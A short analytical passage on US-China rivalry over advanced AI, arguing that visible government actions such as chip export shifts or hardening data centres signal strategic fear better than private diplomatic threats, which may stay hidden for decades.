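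Private threats are hard to rule out. In 1963, Kennedy secretly asked Averell Harriman to sound out Khrushchev about action against China's nuclear programme. If an American or Chinese official has privately told the other side which AI project would be too dangerous to tolerate, historians may not find out for decades.

Behaviour that governments can't hide deserves more weight than their silence. The United States couldn't secretly stop selling H200s to China, withdraw its best models from millions of customers, or move the Abilene data centre under a mountain, and China couldn't secretly buy a million American chips. If either government began to fear for its survival, changes like these would probably be among the first signs outsiders could see.
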